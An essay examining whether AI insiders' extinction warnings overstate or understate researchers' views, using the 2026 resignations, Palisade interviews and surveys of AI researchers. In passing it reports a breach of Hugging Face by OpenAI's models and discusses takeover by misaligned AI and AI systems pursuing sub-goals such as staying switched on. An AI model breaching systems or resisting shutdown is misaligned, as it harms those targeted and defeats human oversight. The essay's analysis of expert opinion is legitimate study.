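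Some people who work on frontier models are both close to the technology and alarmed by it, which makes them a harder case for the theory. Samuel Marks, who leads a team at Anthropic, wrote in a personal capacity that "the more senior the employee, the more concerned they are", as Fortune (2026) reported. The trough can account for this apparent conflict with the UCL team's argument, because MacKenzie asked how close knowledge affects confidence in a technology. Marks added that researchers have no reliable way to align their systems, and his colleague Evan Hubinger had made a similar admission about superintelligence. They sound like engineers who know the weaknesses of their own product. The trough would lead us to expect alarm from such people, so it can't also be a reason to dismiss their alarm.

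However, Coxon also wrote as though superintelligence were close, which fits the theory less well because, under the theory, builders should also doubt that much more powerful systems will arrive soon. Herbert Lin, a security researcher at Stanford University, told CNN that there is something "very seductive" about programming a computer and having it spring to life, and that rapid progress leads people to predict limitless progress. The most certain person in the same report was Thomas Larsen, who forecasts AI development at the AI Futures Project but is not a builder. Asked whether he had any doubts about the path to superintelligence, he answered "It's going to happen", unless people deliberately stop it. One remark is weak evidence, but MacKenzie would expect certainty from someone in roughly Larsen's position.

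It is hard to decide who counts as close. Myanna Lahsen interviewed and observed climate modellers and found it hard to separate the producers of knowledge from its users. She also found that modellers were sometimes worse than users at spotting the faults in their own models. The same difficulty arises at AI companies, whose staff use AI to develop AI. An executive could count as a producer because they direct the research, or as a user because they rely on other people's results. Marks's remark about seniority supports opposite conclusions depending on which we choose.

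Some critics reject the idea that working in the AI industry gives people authority on AI risk. Ball (2026), in *Apocalyptic AI fantasies are a stupid, annoying distraction from its real problems*, argues that it makes them less reliable commentators. Marcus (2026), in *No, Anderson Cooper, AI is not going to kill all humans*, thinks the insiders are sincere and that Coxon was well placed to describe what his colleagues believe. But Marcus sees little reason to credit insiders with expertise outside their technical field, and an argument that AI will cause human extinction has to cover matters such as how wars work.

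Marcus's objection applies equally to researchers who aren't worried, since a university specialist in computer vision has no more training in warfare or pandemics than Hubinger does. Karanam avoids this problem by valuing the UCL answers as evidence of researchers' perceptions, not as predictions. On that reading, the survey can be used to correct a newspaper that says most researchers are preoccupied with extinction, but not to estimate how likely extinction is.

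### Does talk of extinction distract from present harms?

Nature's editors made this charge in the 2023 editorial that quoted Kak. They urged people to "stop talking about tomorrow's AI doomsday when AI poses risks today". If they were right, even a sincere warning would do damage if it did not represent what most researchers think.

Hoes and Gilardi (2025), two political scientists at the University of Zurich, tested the idea on members of the public in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*. They ran three online experiments with 10,800 different people: 3,000 Americans in February 2024, 1,500 Americans and 1,500 Britons in May, and 4,800 Americans in June.

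One group read five headlines, each with a few lines of text, about AI as a threat to humanity's existence. Another group read about AI's immediate harms, a third read about its benefits, and a control group saw no headlines. The researchers had ChatGPT rewrite real headlines in the style of the New York Times so that they would differ in topic but not in tone. Participants then rated how capable AI is of causing various outcomes. In the second and third experiments, they also rated how likely each outcome was within ten years and how large its impact would be.

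The extinction headlines raised participants' ratings of AI's capability to cause existential harm by 0.28 points on a five-point scale in the first experiment and by 0.25 in the third. Concern about immediate harms did not consistently fall. Participants in the third experiment rated immediate harms as more likely than existential ones, and immediate harms remained their main concern after they had read about extinction. They expected the two kinds of harm to have about equal impact if they happened.

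In the second experiment, people who had read about extinction did rate the impact of immediate harms 0.42 points lower on a ten-point scale, which suggests distraction. But the result narrowly missed the usual threshold for statistical significance after a correction for the number of tests (adjusted p = 0.051), and the effect did not appear in the larger third experiment. Hoes and Gilardi had registered 69 hypotheses in advance, so an occasional stray result is to be expected.

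The experiments are good evidence that hearing about extinction doesn't make people stop caring about bias or jobs. In the University of Zurich's *Current AI Risks More Alarming than Apocalyptic Future Scenarios*, Hoes rightly concluded only that discussion of long-term risks does not "automatically" come at the expense of present problems. It might still do so in politics, because a parliament has limited time to divide between issues, while a participant can raise one rating without lowering another. Five headlines are also little exposure compared with the coverage in September 2026.

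People can care about two AI risks at once, but a government may have to choose between them because a policy that reduces one can worsen the other. Narayanan and Kapoor argue that limiting who may build or release powerful models might help contain a superintelligence, but would leave the market to fewer companies and so worsen the concentration of power that worries them.

Extinction warnings may be poor at winning support. Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025) tested messages on 1,063 people. In *From Catastrophic to Concrete*, they argue that extinction warnings have not produced sustained public mobilisation, and that concern rises when messages are about nearer harms such as lost jobs and damage to mental health. Coxon's post, published ten months after their paper, showed that talk of extinction can attract enormous attention, at least for a while.

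### What the view predicts

If public warnings overstate what most researchers think, broad anonymous surveys should find little concern about extinction, however they ask about it. Few researchers should name extinction as their greatest worry, and most should give it a very low probability. The UCL team found that 3% named it as their greatest worry, although Karanam adds that this figure "doesn't tell the full story", because a larger group worried about the control or alignment of advanced AI. The 5% median probability in the survey by Grace and colleagues is harder to reconcile with this view. Defenders can reply, in line with Thomas Dietterich's objection to that survey, that the questions pushed the answers up.

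If this view is right, ordinary papers should also rarely mention extinction, even when they are about safety, future capabilities or AI's effects on society, where an author who feared it could easily bring it up. The view would be hard to defend if those papers mentioned it often, or if researchers turned out to be much more afraid in private than in public.

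## The view that public statements understate what insiders believe

Some people inside the frontier companies say that researchers there are much more afraid in private than their public statements suggest. Jacob Coxon made this accusation in September 2026, and over the next three weeks more than a dozen current and former employees of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind spoke publicly about the danger. If they are right, cautiously worded open letters may understate what their signatories fear. Surveys of published authors may miss that fear entirely, because few of the authors work at frontier companies.

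### Three weeks in September

Coxon posted his resignation on 8 September. According to TechSpot, he had worked on pretraining for three years, almost all of them at OpenAI, and had moved to Anthropic only in July. He wrote that those who build AI "earnestly believe" it could kill everyone before the end of the decade. In the same post, he alleged that many executives "couch their phrasing in the press to sound sensible" but express fear in private. The post, one of several in a thread, had 24.1 million views when Zeteo's *The AI Apocalypse?* (2026) reproduced it two days later.

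In the text printed by TheWrap, he said that many people at OpenAI had "not deeply internalized the civilizational stakes", whereas people at Anthropic understood the stakes but felt locked in a race because they believed nobody else would act responsibly. The July breach of Hugging Face by OpenAI's models helped spur him to speak, although he stressed that the problem was broader, as Hall reported in *AI insiders fear extinction. Security experts see a familiar fight*.

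Evan Hubinger, still at Anthropic, agreed with Coxon the same day. He estimated the chance of extinction within a decade at more than 10%, but wrote that the risk from present models is low. He worried about superintelligence arising from recursive self-improvement, which he said was happening faster than Anthropic had expected. His colleague Samuel Marks wrote that extinction, or something similarly bad, "could happen in the next few years", and that concern rises with seniority. Marks also wrote that many staff at AI companies "desperately want to slow down", but that their employers carry on because of commercial incentives and because they think less responsible developers would overtake them.

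The three men gave different deadlines, and only Hubinger gave a probability. News reports sometimes merged their statements. The Los Angeles Times article *Is there really a 10% chance AI could kill us all?* correctly quoted Hubinger as saying "within the next decade", but its summary applied his 10% to "this decade", which would leave about four years.

Anthropic's staff discussed the resignation in a company chat, and The New York Times saw some of the messages. Its report, which The Straits Times also ran as *Inside the snowballing conversations at AI companies about a doomsday*, quotes one employee: "It's what we've all been saying. It's just public-facing now." Another wrote approvingly that "Jacob took the group chat public". A dozen employees of several companies described similar conversations in office channels, encrypted chats and private dinners. Nine sources said that staff of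 OpenAI, Anthropic and DeepMind had already met after the July breach, and that many of them agreed AI was advancing too fast. By September some were urging their executives to pause.

More people then spoke under their own names. Andreas Kirsch of DeepMind wrote on 11 September that he was "worried that AI will kill us all". Three days later Bilal Chughtai, who had recently resigned from DeepMind, wrote that AI "has the potential to kill us all". Wu (2026) reports in *AI may 'kill us all', says Google DeepMind researcher in exit post* that Chughtai was nevertheless optimistic about avoiding this. Kanchwala (2026) reports in *'AI Has The Potential To Kill Us All'* that Josh Engels, who also left DeepMind, thought advanced systems could cause serious harm within five years. Alex Turner said he had left DeepMind in June over concerns like Coxon's, Novara Media reported in *Anthropic Researcher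 Warns AI ‘Could Kill Us All Within a Decade’*.

Fortune (2026) counted Coxon's post as at least the fifth notable safety-motivated departure or mass statement from frontier companies since 2023. The earlier ones had not drawn the same open support from colleagues who were still employed.

At the end of the month Palisade Research, an AI safety non-profit, released video interviews with twelve current and former employees of frontier companies. Neel Nanda, a research scientist at DeepMind, put the chance of human extinction from AI at 10% or more and called that "ridiculously high", according to a Reuters report published in The Jerusalem Post as *AI researchers warn companies rushing self-improving systems despite safety risk*. Juan Felipe Ceron Uribe, who works on alignment at OpenAI, said it was "anybody's guess" whether AI would cure cancer, take every job or leave everyone dead. Geoffrey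 Irving, who has worked at both companies, compared humanity's chances to a coin toss, according to SMARTmania's Czech report *Šance na vyhynutí lidstva existuje, tvrdí bývalý výzkumník velkých AI laboratoří*.

Employees in the videos insisted that their fears were sincere, not marketing. They also said their companies celebrate people who build new models more than those who urge caution. Mary Phuong of DeepMind instead invited viewers to be suspicious of her motives, since an AI company pays her salary.

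### Why private fear might count for more

People who think public statements are too mild point out that staff at frontier companies see models before release, watch them fail in tests, and know how much of the research AI already does. They also argue that employees risk more by sounding alarmed than by giving a calm interview. An employee who says the company's product could kill everyone risks losing a job and the respect of colleagues. At OpenAI and Anthropic, which were both preparing to sell shares to the public, the employee might also lose a good deal of money.

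If executives sound reassuring because it is good for business, their reassuring statements are weaker evidence of what they believe than their alarming ones. Suppose half of all executives are privately worried about extinction. When a reporter calls, 90% of the unworried executives and 60% of the worried ones sound reassuring, and the rest sound alarming. A reader who hears a reassuring answer should lower the chance that the speaker is worried from 50% to 40%, while a reader who hears an alarming answer should raise it to 80%.

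The result depends on the assumption that voicing alarm harms the speaker, which Big Technology's *It's Time to Bring Some Sanity to the AI Risk Conversation* partly supports. It argues that warnings of extinction are terrible marketing because they invite pauses that would hurt companies' revenue and share sales. For an individual, however, speaking out can lead to podcast appearances, a book deal or a job with a campaign group. Chughtai's next job was at BlueDot Impact, a non-profit that trains people in AI safety, where his warning is unlikely to have counted against him. Hubinger kept his position at Anthropic. None of this makes them insincere, but it suggests that the penalty for speaking openly varies a lot, and that for a safety researcher in September 2026 it may have been low.

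Companies may also benefit from some fear of AI. Juan Andrés Guerrero-Saade, a cybersecurity researcher who sits on OpenAI's Frontier Risk Council, called the extinction arguments "sci-fi" in Gulf News' *A look at AI doomsday scenarios* and said they help frontier companies recruit "certain types of folks". If so, an executive who isn't worried also has a reason to sound worried, and an alarming statement is weaker evidence of what the speaker believes than it is in the example above.

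A sincere warning is evidence of what someone believes, but its value as evidence about the world depends on the basis for that belief. The argument from inside knowledge is weaker than it first appears. OpenAI had disclosed the breach of Hugging Face that helped push Coxon to speak, and outsiders could study it too. In Hall's article, Artem Dinaburg, chief research scientist at the security company Trail of Bits, regards the known incidents as mostly security failures and thinks better security practice is a more achievable first step. He declined to predict what future systems might do. Coxon admitted that it is "very difficult to convey specific scenarios" in which AI ends humanity. Insiders might still have seen worrying results that their employers have not published, but the September statements contain few such results.

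### How a common belief can stay out of sight

Social scientists have studied how an opinion can be widespread in a group but rarely voiced in public. The economist Timur Kuran coined the term preference falsification for saying in public what one does not believe in private, usually to avoid disapproval or punishment. He used it to explain why the East European revolutions of 1989 surprised nearly everyone, including many people who took part in them. In his account, citizens who hated their governments had praised them in public for years, so they could not tell how many others felt the same way.

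Pluralistic ignorance occurs when most members of a group misjudge what most of the others think. The psychologists Deborah Prentice and Dale Miller found it among Princeton students in the early 1990s. The average student was uneasy about the amount of drinking on campus but thought other students were more comfortable with it. Students inferred each other's opinions from behaviour, which hid the doubts many of them shared.

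When researchers keep their fears private, one public statement can prompt others to speak. Suppose all ten members of a research team privately fear a catastrophe. One will say so whatever the others do, the second will speak once one colleague has, the third once two have, and so on up to the tenth, who waits for nine. The first person speaks, and soon all ten have. But if the second person is slightly more timid and also waits for two colleagues, nobody follows the first, and to an outsider only one member appears worried. All ten hold the same beliefs in both cases, so the number who speak out is a poor measure of how many are afraid.

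Connor Leahy of ControlAI, a non-profit that lobbies for AI regulation, told The New York Times that there had been a "shroud of not speaking too publicly" in the industry, because people feared seeming too alarmist or extreme, and that there was now "a bit of a dam break". The sequence of statements after 8 September fits his description, but it also fits a simpler explanation, that the July breach frightened many people at about the same time and they spoke up when journalists started asking. More than 1,100 company employees had already signed *Pacing the Frontier* in July, so insiders had begun to speak out before Coxon resigned.

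The chat messages suggest that pluralistic ignorance was not much of a problem inside Anthropic. If Coxon's post was "what we've all been saying", his colleagues knew roughly what the others thought, and only outsiders did not. His charge against executives also does not quite amount to preference falsification, because choosing mild words for a newspaper is different from denying a fear. Many people speak more carefully to strangers than to colleagues. An executive who tells a reporter that AI carries "serious risks" and tells a colleague "this could kill us" may be expressing the same belief in different registers.

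Some views also stay private because nobody writes them down. The introduction to *Big Picture AI Safety* (2024), a set of interviews with 17 safety experts, notes that many ideas in the field exist only in people's heads and in "lunchtime conversations at AI labs". Its author conducted the interviews partly because the literature could not show which views were common and which were fringe. On this account, a survey would find opinions missing from published papers even if nobody were afraid to speak.

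The same social pressure can also silence sceptics. Where alarm is the respectable view, as it may be on an AI safety team, someone who dismisses the risk of extinction has a reason to keep quiet. This becomes more likely after a cascade. Kuran noticed that once a regime falls, people who had been content with it claim that they had always opposed it. Some of those who joined in late September had probably been worried for years, and others may have joined because worry was now expected of them.

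### The colleagues who laughed

In the weeks after Coxon's post, the BBC spoke to several people who had worked at companies including OpenAI, Meta and DeepMind and doubted that AI would cause mass death. Mesazhi's *Jo të gjithë punonjësit e AI-së besojnë se inteligjenca artificiale mund të zhdukë njerëzimin*, an Albanian account of the interviews, reports that some responded to the warnings with "Lol" and "Haaaaaa". They objected that the claims rest on very hypothetical scenarios without concrete evidence. One former OpenAI employee, who had known Coxon when they both worked there, found the new fear exaggerated because it lacked detail. This person was not named, so anonymity did not lead to a more fearful answer in this case.

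Colin Fraser, a data scientist at Meta, gave the most direct argument, saying he sees no real evidence that AI models will inevitably pursue goals that lead to human deaths. Hubinger could agree, since a person can put the chance of extinction above 10% without thinking it inevitable. The two probably disagree about whether to assign a substantial probability to a possible mechanism before anyone has seen it operate.

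Rishub Jain, who spent seven years at DeepMind before founding the safety company Sampura Research, offered a different explanation for the laughter. Jain said that people have discussed the idea for many years, and that AI staff "did not wake up last week" thinking that AI would kill everyone. If so, the joke was partly about the public's surprise, which is close to what the Anthropic employee meant by "what we've all been saying". Axios similarly observed that the panic began when millions of people learned that leading researchers routinely calculate the odds of human extinction. Jain's account fits Coxon's claim that such talk is common inside the companies, though Jain thinks experts are much more nuanced about it than the headlines were.

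Sara Hooker, who has worked with Google and co-founded the AI company Adaption, is another sceptic who spoke openly. She said in NDTV's *Extinction Not A Credible Risk* that the possibility of extinction does not keep her up at night, and named misinformation among the serious risks. She recalled that Altman once thought GPT-2, which now looks primitive, too dangerous to release. She also asked why company leaders who say they are worried do not act on their worries in their daily work, since they control the technology. The inaction she describes is hard to reconcile with the view that executives are secretly terrified. Marks's explanation, that each company fears losing the race to a worse one, may be correct, but ambitious executives would also have a motive to believe it.

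### Two sets of volunteers

Neither the frightened employees in Palisade's videos nor the amused ones the BBC spoke to were chosen to represent the industry. According to SMARTmania, Palisade acknowledges in its published answers to common questions that it approached people through its own contacts, that those who agreed were mostly people with something to say, and that members of safety teams are over-represented. Palisade had released 12 of its 22 interviews, and only one of those 12 participants, Jeffrey Ladish, had worked at Anthropic. The BBC's group was also selective, since it consisted of people willing to mock a popular warning.

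Neither collection shows what share of insiders hold a given view. In a company of 3,000 employees, 150 people would seriously fear extinction if the share were 5%, enough to fill the Palisade series twelve times over. If it were 60%, 1,800 would. Either company could easily produce a dozen worried witnesses or a dozen scornful ones. Coxon's "many executives" and Marks's "many AI developer staff" don't establish a share either. Both were in a position to notice what colleagues thought, but they naturally spent most of their time with their own teams, and Coxon had about two months to learn how people talk at Anthropic.

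Coxon, Hubinger and Marks had all worked at Anthropic, while the BBC's sceptics came from OpenAI, Meta and DeepMind, so both sides could be describing their own workplaces accurately. Coxon's remark that many at OpenAI have not taken in the stakes fits this explanation, though it is hard to reconcile with his broader statement about what "the people building AI" believe. But company culture can't be the whole explanation, because people at the same company disagree. Nanda, Kirsch and Phuong work at DeepMind, where Jain spent seven years. The proportion of staff who hold each view is unknown.

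The evidence establishes only that talk of extinction is ordinary in parts of the frontier companies, and that at least some employees were franker with one another than with the public before September. Hubinger and the chat messages support Coxon on this, and Jain, a sceptical witness, agrees that the idea was familiar. Testimony is still the only evidence of how many executives share the fear and how far their public statements understate it.

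### What anonymous answers from company staff should show

If public statements understate what insiders believe, staff at frontier companies should describe the risk as more serious when they answer anonymously. Researchers could test this by putting the same question to similar staff, some named and some anonymous. Comparing executives' interviews with a survey of all employees wouldn't test it, because the two groups may hold different views. Amodei and Altman publicly backed slower development in September, which left less room for private opinion to be more pessimistic than public statements. A survey that found no gap in December would therefore not prove that there was none in June.

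AIWI, a non-profit that works on protections for AI employees, has designed an anonymous survey for staff at Google DeepMind, OpenAI, Microsoft AI, xAI, Anthropic and Meta. AIWI says the questions cover the concerns staff could raise, the barriers to speaking up and how companies handle those concerns. The survey also includes trivial questions that only an employee could answer, to exclude impostors without collecting names. The results could show how often fear of consequences keeps staff quiet, but probably not how likely staff think extinction is, because that is not among the listed topics. AIWI says it will not compare companies with one another.

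Survey researchers have a way to measure opinions that people may hide even in an anonymous survey. They randomly assign respondents to two groups. One group sees four harmless statements, and the other sees the same four plus a sensitive one, such as "I think AI is more likely than not to cause human extinction." Respondents report only how many statements they agree with. If the first group averages 2.1 and the second 2.4, about 30% of staff accept the sensitive statement, and the survey has shown this without anyone having to say so directly. If only 10% accept it when asked directly, about 20% of staff are concealing their view. The method needs hundreds of respondents in each group to give a usable answer, but frontier companies employ enough people.

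If the view is right, concern should also rise with seniority, as Marks said it does. Nobody has published figures that would confirm his impression, and Wu described Coxon himself as a rank-and-file developer. Even if senior staff are more worried, inside knowledge might not be the cause. Some of Anthropic's founders left OpenAI partly because of disagreements over safety, so the new company's most senior people may have been worried before they had any inside knowledge. If senior staff worry more because they see more, people should become more worried as they rise through a company, and the pattern should also appear at companies like Meta, whose founders did not set out to make AI safe.

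## The view that the records differ because they answer different questions

People who sign the extinction statement agree that the risk of extinction from AI deserves priority. Respondents to the survey by Grace and colleagues estimated how probable the risk is, while O'Donovan and colleagues asked researchers what worries them most. Researchers who publish a paper report a result, which may have nothing to do with risk. On this view, one researcher can do all four honestly and still seem to contradict themselves.

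### A field of 1,000 researchers

In a hypothetical field of 1,000 AI researchers, everyone says exactly what they think and gives extinction from AI a 5% probability. When asked for their main worry, 34 of them (3.4%) name extinction and the rest name something else, such as misinformation or lost jobs. All 1,000 would sign a sentence saying that reducing the risk of extinction should be a global priority. A journalist could cite the signatures to report unanimous alarm, or the 3.4% to report that hardly any of them care about extinction.

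The first two figures match the survey results, but the signing rate is invented. A real letter produces a count of signatures, and nobody knows how many other researchers would have signed if asked.

The 1,000 researchers could reasonably consider extinction risk a global priority while worrying more about other risks. A 5% chance of losing eight billion people amounts to 400 million expected deaths, which is easily enough to justify a global priority, and the world can have several global priorities at once. But people tend to worry about what is near and likely. Someone who sees fake videos every week and thinks there is a 5% chance of extinction some decades away may well worry more about the videos.

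Still, a person who gave extinction a 5% chance and ranked their worries by expected deaths would put it first. The 966 may not rank worries that way, may not take their own 5% very seriously, or may have had mostly disempowerment in mind, which the actual survey question also covered. Katja Grace, in AI Impacts' *FAQ*, says it is unclear how much of the probability respondents meant for literal extinction, and that researchers often seem to voice more concern about other issues.

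A real gap can appear in this field without changing any of the three figures. Suppose 100 researchers think the probability is 30%, the other 900 still say 5%, and the organisers of a letter approach only the worried 100. The median for the field stays at 5%, but the signatories' median is 30%, so the people who speak for the field are far more alarmed than the rest of it. Or suppose all 1,000 believe the probability is 20% but say 5% whenever someone could trace the answer to them, so that only an anonymous survey would reveal the gap.

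| Figure | No gap | Unusually worried signatories | Concealed fear |
|---|---|---|---|
| Median probability, answers given by name | 5% | 5% | 5% |
| Share naming extinction as main worry | 3.4% | 3.4% | 3.4% |
| Share who would sign if asked | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Median probability among actual signatories, by name | 5% | 30% | 5% |
| Median probability, answers given anonymously | 5% | 5% | 20% |

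Comparing a signing rate with a median, or a median with a list of main worries, therefore can't show that public statements overstate or understate anything. Researchers can detect either kind of gap only by putting the same question to two groups, or to one group in two settings.

### People who answered more than one question

Some real signatories resemble the imaginary ones. Within days of signing the extinction statement, the security expert Bruce Schneier wrote in *On the Catastrophic Risk of AI* (2023) that he did not think AI could cause human extinction. He had read the statement as a comparison with pandemics and nuclear war, and thought AI was "a risk worth taking seriously, but not something to panic over". The coverage surprised him, including the New York Times headline "A.I. Poses 'Risk of Extinction,' Industry Leaders Warn" and a similar one from the BBC.

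Schneier is an imperfect example, because the sentence he signed does refer to "the risk of extinction from AI". He conceded that he should have paid attention to the word "extinction" and should learn not to sign group statements. His signature and his estimate differ partly because he was answering two different questions and partly because he misread one of them. Signatories of the longer pause letter were also relaxed about the details. Benjamin Rosman, a computer scientist in South Africa, told Struckman and Kupiec: "Obviously you don't agree with everything when you sign a document like this."

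A survey at a Harvard talk in March 2026 provides better evidence, because the same people answered both kinds of question. Kestin and Soares (2026), in *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event*, adapted the probability question from Grace and colleagues and also asked how far people agreed with the exact wording of the extinction statement. Before the talk, 57% of the 89 people who completed both rounds put the probability of extinction or severe disempowerment at 40% or more, assuming that companies carried on largely unimpeded. But 93% agreed with the statement, so at least 36% chose a probability below 40% and still agreed. The respondents were members of the public interested in the subject, so the figures don't measure AI researchers' views, but they do show that agreement with the statement is a poor guide to a person's probability estimate.

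Priority also depends on timing. In *Is Avoiding Extinction from AI Really an Urgent Priority?* (2023), Lazar, Howard and Narayanan argued that a global priority should be urgent as well as important. They said that if the signatories really thought existing systems or their immediate successors might kill everyone, the industry leaders among them should have shut down their data centres at once. They suspected that most signatories thought runaway AI was still a way off and would need an unforeseeable scientific advance. In that case, they argued, more urgent harms deserved more weight. Schneier agreed with them, although he had signed. The three authors' guess about timing may have been right in 2023, but it no longer fits everyone who works on frontier models. Evan Hubinger's estimate of more than 10%, for example, covers only the next decade.

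### "AI researchers" are several populations

The third view also holds that the records come from different groups of people. The extinction statement again illustrates this, because pollsters have put the same wording to several audiences, though on different dates. According to Kestin and Soares, about 40% of 273 Harvard undergraduates agreed with it in 2024, compared with 70% of 1,001 American voters in July 2023 and the 93% at the Harvard talk.

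The differences are also large among specialists. In February 2026 the organisers of a meeting on existential risk asked attendees for the probability of human extinction or permanent disempowerment before 2100. The 59 answers reported in *Survey of AI safety leaders on x-risk* had a median of 25%, five times the median Grace and colleagues found when they asked AI authors a similar question. Few of those attendees would have come if they had thought the risk negligible. One commenter objected that the organisers had mostly invited people with similar opinions.

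Answers from the same 59 people also show how much the probability people assign to a risk can differ from the priority they give it. Asked whether the field should spend more or less on each risk, they leaned slightly towards spending less on takeover by misaligned AI (a mean of −0.14 on a scale from −2 to +2) and wanted more spent on the danger of people using AI to seize power (+0.78). Respondents who expected AGI after 2032 account for nearly all of the lean towards spending less on misaligned takeover, and some respondents may have assumed a fixed budget, which would force them to cut something. A person can also consistently believe that a danger is very serious and that it already gets its share of the money.

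Severin Field compared safety researchers with other AI experts in *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*. Field emailed about 1,090 people, most of whom had published at NeurIPS, a leading machine-learning conference, and 111 replied. Two thirds of the respondents were academics and 16% worked in industry. Only about 9% were safety researchers, most of them from the Cambridge fellowship that funded the study. Respondents rated how well they knew four concepts from machine learning and four from AI safety, and then how much they agreed with nine statements, on a scale from 1 to 5.

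The groups differed sharply on whether catastrophic risks are generally overstated. Safety researchers averaged 1.57, academics 3.27 and people in industry 3.57. All three groups leaned towards agreeing that technical AI researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks, with averages of 4.71, 3.95 and 3.71. The gap between safety researchers and industry is half as large on the second statement, so the size of the disagreement depends on the question.

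Some respondents also gave answers that look contradictory. 77% agreed that researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks and 43% agreed that such risks are overstated, so at least about a fifth must have agreed with both. Both answers make sense for someone who thinks the danger is real but smaller than newspapers suggest.

### Does knowledge raise concern?

Field also found that the respondents least familiar with safety concepts were the least concerned. Of all respondents, 63% had never heard of one such concept, instrumental convergence, or had heard only the name. It is the idea that AI systems with very different goals would tend to pursue the same sub-goals, such as staying switched on. (The abstract gives 21% as the share who had heard of it, but in the detailed results 21% is the share who knew it well or fairly well.) Among people who knew about scalable oversight, meaning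 methods for supervising systems more capable than their supervisors, 15% agreed that we can always turn off an AI that behaves badly, compared with 41% of the rest.

Field suggests that some scepticism comes from not knowing the research rather than from rejecting it, but the correlation is weak. Familiarity with instrumental convergence correlates at −0.23 with the belief that catastrophic risks are overstated, so it accounts for about 5% of the variation in answers. Much of that correlation could come from the few safety researchers, who know the concepts well and are very worried. Knowing whether it also holds among the academics alone would be more informative.

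If knowledge raises concern, teaching people the arguments should make them more worried. To test this, Field gave each respondent one of four short passages at random. Three were warnings about technology, including one by the computer scientist Stuart Russell, and the fourth was a magazine article that didn't mention existential risk. Concern rose slightly, but not by enough to rule out chance. A passage that takes less than five minutes to read is a weak substitute for knowing the subject. Only 87 people reached the last part of the survey, or roughly 22 for each passage, so the experiment could easily have missed a moderate effect.

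The Harvard audience heard about an hour of argument and discussion. Of the 15 people who had previously heard only a little about the subject, 60% raised their estimates afterwards and none lowered them. None of the ten self-described experts raised their estimates, and two lowered them. Some listeners may have felt pressure to agree with the speaker, Nate Soares, who co-wrote both the study and the book under discussion. Familiarity had not predicted people's estimates before the talk, but afterwards the less familiar gave higher ones, which is the opposite of Field's pattern. That may be because people who knew little about the subject and weren't worried about it did not attend.

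Grace's much larger sample is better evidence on how knowledge and concern are related among AI researchers. According to AI Impacts, respondents who had given little or very little thought to the social impacts of smarter-than-human machines had a median answer of 5%, the same as the whole sample. Those who had thought about it a lot gave answers that were at most somewhat higher. If knowledge strongly affected concern, the difference would probably have been larger, though having thought about a subject isn't the same as knowing its literature.

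It is also plausible that worry came first for Field's safety researchers, since someone who thinks the risk is nonsense is unlikely to apply for a fellowship to study it. Field surveyed people only after they had learned the concepts, so the study can't show whether worry or knowledge came first. Expecting AGI may also contribute to both, since people who expect it have reason to read about its dangers and to fear them. Field's safety researchers mostly rejected the statement that AGI is too far away to worry about, while the academics were divided. O'Donovan and colleagues report that in the UCL survey, 5% of those who thought AGI inevitable named existential risk or alignment as their main worry, compared with 1% of those who did not.

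On this evidence, hearing the arguments can raise newcomers' concern, at least for an evening, but self-selection probably explains more of the difference in concern between safety specialists and other researchers. The other researchers' low concern is therefore not good evidence that they are merely uninformed.

### What the other two views reply

People who think public statements understate private fear can accept all of this and still point to Jacob Coxon's charge against executives, which differences between populations can't explain. Coxon later told WIRED that colleagues at Anthropic used the words "endgame" and "crunch time", according to International Business Times Australia's *Former Anthropic Researcher Quits, Warning AI Builders Fear It Could Kill Us*.

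Different questions may explain some of these cases. In the same round of interviews, Coxon told CNN that current models pose no risk of extinction and told the Wall Street Journal that things could be out of control by the end of the following year. Both statements can be true, because the first is about present systems and the second is about future ones. An executive might seem inconsistent in the same way, without hiding anything, if a reporter asked about today's product and a colleague asked about the product after next. But if both asked about the same product and got different answers, this view could not explain the difference.

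Those who think public statements exaggerate complain that, even if the figures are compatible, somebody chooses which ones the public hears. Mint's *How would AI actually kill us all?*, for example, quoted Hubinger's figure of over 10% in its second paragraph. The choice of survey question also matters. O'Donovan and colleagues object that asking for a probability treats researchers as having privileged access to the future and leaves no room for other ways of thinking about risk.

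This is a fair criticism of much of the coverage, but the press has also reported the low figure, and the people who publicise that figure can misread it too. Karanam titled her article on the UCL results *Are AI researchers concerned about the existential threat of AI? Our survey suggests not*. The survey asked for one main worry, so it can't show that the other 97% are unconcerned. The same title would have fitted the results in the imaginary field, where every researcher gives extinction a 5% chance and wants governments to treat it as a priority.

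### What the view predicts

If the third view is right, most of the gap should disappear when members of one population answer the same question. Researchers who publish at the same conferences should give similar probabilities whether or not they signed the extinction statement, and their answers should hardly change when they are anonymous. If one sample answered all three questions, many respondents should support the statement, give a modest probability and name some other harm as their main worry.

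The view is easy to defend against contrary evidence, because its supporters can explain any remaining difference by dividing the population again, for example by treating signatories as a separate population. A fair test would have to define the groups before anyone answers, by something other than concern about AI, such as where people publish or who employs them.

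## What researchers answer when surveyed

In September 2026, AI Impacts published its fourth survey of AI researchers. The median respondent put the chance that AI will cause human extinction, or a similarly severe and permanent loss of human power, at 10%, up from 5% on the same question in the previous round. According to Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), a Hungarian report on the results, the researchers answered in December 2024. The breaches and resignations of 2026 therefore can't explain the increase.

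### The early surveys

An earlier short questionnaire went to four groups of experts in 2012 and 2013. Their median forecast gave an even chance of high-level machine intelligence by some time between 2040 and 2050. They put the chance that this would turn out "bad" or "extremely bad" for humanity at about one in three. That is much higher than 10%, but "bad" includes many outcomes short of extinction.

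AI Impacts ran its first survey in 2016. Its second, in 2022, had 738 respondents, all of whom had published at NeurIPS or ICML, two machine-learning conferences. In every round since 2016, the median respondent has put the probability of extinction or something comparable at 5% or more, although the questions have varied a little.

Respondents' forecasts of when powerful AI would arrive changed much more. Portfolio lists the year by which they thought machines would have a 50% chance of doing every task better and more cheaply than people. It was 2061 in the 2016 survey, 2059 in the 2022 survey and 2047 in the 2023 survey. ChatGPT and GPT-4 came out between the last two. The median estimate of extinction risk hardly moved over the same period, so many researchers apparently came to expect powerful AI sooner without thinking it more dangerous.

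### The 2023 survey

For the third round, in October 2023, AI Impacts wrote to about 20,000 people, everyone it could reach who had recently published at five leading conferences or in the *Journal of Machine Learning Research*, and 2,778 took part. The survey had too many questions for one person to answer, so the team showed most of them to a random subset of respondents. Only about a quarter of the sample answered a particular extinction question because the others answered a different version. Critics sometimes concluded, wrongly, that the others had skipped it.

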